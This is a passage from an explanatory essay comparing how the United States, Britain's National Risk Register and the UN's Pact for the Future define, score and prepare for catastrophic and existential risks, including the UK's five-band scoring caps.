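The wording of the Act makes delay easy. It sets no deadline for the annex, and the deadlines for the exercise and the follow-up report start only after the previous step, so neither can be late if the annex never appears. The next assessment does have a deadline, but it isn't due until December 2033, when the official American assessment of AI risk could be nine years old.

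FEMA has also had less capacity to do the work. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that more than 4,300 employees left FEMA in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before. FEMA rescinded its strategic plan in the same year and has no overall direction to guide staffing decisions. These losses affect the agency responsible for the annex, although they did not come from a decision about catastrophic risk in particular.

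Proposals to reform FEMA are also in tension with the Act. A bill in Congress and the final recommendations of a presidential review council, published in May 2026, both suggest that states should do more, according to the Congressional Research Service. That might work well for floods and tornadoes, but the Act requires planners to assume that the states can barely function.

### How Britain scores disasters

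The UK government publishes the *National Risk Register* (2025), which is based on a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. Departments consider seven kinds of impact, including effects on human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, then combine them into one overall impact score. The next table gives the bands for deaths and likelihood, which are the same as in the *National Risk Register 2023* (2023).

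| Score | Deaths | Chance of happening at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 9–40 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 41–200 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 25% |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks, because malicious threats can change faster.

Nearly all the disasters in the dispute over extinction would score 5 for deaths. A factory explosion that killed 1,100 people would get the same score for deaths as a plague that killed 30 million. The upper limit of each band is about five times that of the band before. If the scale continued past 5 at that rate, COVID-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, would score 8, the plague 11, and human extinction 14.

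Rare disasters also get low likelihood scores. Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century is equivalent to about 0.1% over two years, which scores 1. A supereruption, with about a 0.03% chance over five years, also scores 1.

Suppose one hazard has a 10% chance in five years of killing 2,000 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 30 million. The first causes 200 expected deaths and the second 30,000. Both score 5 for deaths, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1, so the first looks more serious even though the second has 150 times as many expected deaths. This happens even when everyone counted is British and alive today, so it does not depend on how future generations are valued.

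The government may never score some of the worst possibilities, because it bases each score on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes "highly unlikely extremes", according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. An engineered disease that killed half the population would probably be excluded as an extreme, unless the classified assessment deals with it separately.

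The scores also focus on harm inside Britain. In 2025, the government gave "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" a 4 for impact and a 4 for likelihood, while a power cut across Britain scores 5 for impact. A war between India and Pakistan might fit the nuclear description, and in the smallest such war that Xia and colleagues modelled, the explosions kill 27 million people. British planners have good reason to prepare for the power cut, but the scores don't rank events by how much people would suffer.

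A scale like this suits its main users, who are emergency planners, businesses and charities. They want to know what to prepare for in the next few years, and a hospital can do little about a supervolcano. The government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of water, instead of writing a plan for every possible disaster. Stockpiles and response teams would help in a disaster that no one had foreseen, but they might be overwhelmed if it was 1,000 times larger than the one they were built for. A score of 5 does not distinguish between disasters of these two sizes.

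#### Slow dangers and later reforms

The register covers only "acute" risks, meaning separate events that need an emergency response. Since 2023 it has excluded "chronic" risks, which do their damage gradually. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament on how the government had considered climate tipping points, the minister Jarvis (2025) said that the register deals with events likely to occur within two to five years, and that officials consider long-term trends when they review those events. A gradual loss of human control to AI would also fall outside the register.

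The UK government now assesses these longer-term dangers separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers AI, climate change and engineering biology, along with subjects such as plant pests and foodborne disease. The analysis uses a different method because the government thinks ordinary estimates of probability and impact work badly for problems with no clear beginning or end. That is probably true, but the different method makes it hard to compare permanent loss of control over AI with a flood, and ministers have to choose between spending on the two.

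In its December 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee had already criticized the government's risk management system as too centralized, too secretive and too focused on immediate crises. The committee wanted a chief risk officer and an independent office for preparedness. The government instead appointed a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office and published a resilience framework in 2022.

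The official inquiry into COVID-19 led to more reforms. Officials now update the classified assessment continuously, and use several scenarios where one might mislead. The UK government (2025) also described internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which set out the roles of the Cabinet Office and other departments. These plans may be the most important change, since they give responsibilities to named officials, but they aren't public.

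The 2026 edition kept 5 as the highest impact score. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from a professional body for people who plan for disruptions, reports that the two most severe risks were a pandemic and a failure of the water supply, both potentially catastrophic and highly likely. The government raised the impact of a water failure to 5 after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than expected. This gave it the same impact score as a pandemic, which could not be scored any higher.

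### Complex global shocks

The United Nations has used existential language more freely than either country. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), has "global and existential catastrophes" in its subtitle. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance funded its literature review and survey, so people concerned with the far future have had some influence on what the UN studies. Willis and colleagues quote a UNDRR definition that includes "the irreversible end of development" as well as extinction, which is closer to Bostrom's idea than the American definition is.

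In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" that would bring governments, UN agencies, banks and businesses together quickly when a disaster hit many countries at once. Some governments worried that it would give the Secretary-General too much power or duplicate the work of existing bodies.

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. They warned of catastrophic and existential risks in its opening, but the section on emergencies deals with complex global shocks, which are events that severely harm a large share of the world's countries and people and affect several parts of society at once. An armed conflict isn't such a shock in itself, though its effects could amount to one. Leaders asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of improving the UN's response within his existing authority and in consultation with member states, but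 the Pact didn't create the emergency platform he had proposed.

The strongest language about existential risk came with the weakest duty to act. The definition of a shock would still cover a famine that killed hundreds of millions of people, because it doesn't require extinction or any particular number of deaths.

### How the three approaches differ

| | United States, 2022 Act | Britain, National Risk Register | United Nations, Pact for the Future |
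|---|---|---|---|
| Who has authority? | Homeland Security and FEMA coordinate but gain no new powers | The department responsible for each risk, with the Cabinet Office | Member states; the Secretary-General keeps his existing powers |
| Which hazards qualify? | Anything that could seriously harm civilization, with six kinds as examples | Sudden events likely enough in the next two or five years; slow dangers go elsewhere | Shocks that affect many countries and several sectors |
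| What can officials measure? | Likelihood and consequences, where evidence allows | Likelihood and seven kinds of impact, capped at 5 | No agreed scale |
| Does irreversible harm count? | Extinction has its own definition; other permanent losses don't | Duration affects the score, but permanence has no score of its own | Not in the definition of a shock |

The British system goes furthest in assigning risks to particular departments, but it makes the least provision for the worst disasters. The two are probably connected, because a department can plan for a two-week flood but has little idea what to do about the end of civilization. A government could still do both. It could keep the present scores for emergency planners and, for every risk that scores 5, add a rough number of deaths and a judgement about whether the country or the world could recover.

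#### The case for each kind of language

Existential language makes officials consider outcomes they would otherwise leave out. The American Act names extinction and requires a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, so the assessors couldn't discard the extremes as British officials do. People also need a system that records differences in scale because they can't rely on instinct to notice them. Willis and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that each increase in the size of a disaster affects people less than the last, which he calls "psychic numbing". Someone may therefore feel much the same about one million deaths and one billion.

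The word "existential" is easily applied to more than extinction, and officials have used it that way. A US defense secretary called climate change an existential threat, and Kamala Harris, as vice president, said that harms AI was already causing also feel existential to many people. If every serious danger is called existential, the word no longer directs attention to the worst outcomes.

Describing risks as catastrophic rather than existential suits the agencies that have to prepare for them. FEMA knows how to supply food and water after a disaster, and British officials know how to plan for hospitals without power. Describing risks this way also requires less agreement about ethics. A programme meant to save people now alive is more likely to survive an election, as Shulman and Thornley argued.

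An agency can meet a catastrophic-risk standard by planning only for disasters it already understands. A water failure and a plague that kills millions both count as catastrophic, but the water failure is much easier to plan for. Critics who say that extinction-focused priorities make mass death look minor should dislike this as much as longtermists do, because a cap at 1,000 deaths hides the difference between thousands of victims and millions.

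No one has shown that either kind of language changed what a government spent or how many people a disaster killed. To find out whether the American Act did, researchers would need to compare budgets and plans from before and after 2022, but the most relevant plans are secret or unfinished. The British government publishes the scores in its register but not most of the decisions that ministers make with them.

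COVID-19 is the best test so far of whether governments prepare for the catastrophes they identify, and the result is discouraging. British governments had listed a pandemic among the gravest risks for years, using an influenza-like illness as their planning scenario. They had called the danger catastrophic and assigned it to a department, but the government still lacked much of what it needed when the disease arrived. In the foreword to the 2025 register, the minister Pat McFadden admitted that Britain had not been as prepared as it should have been.
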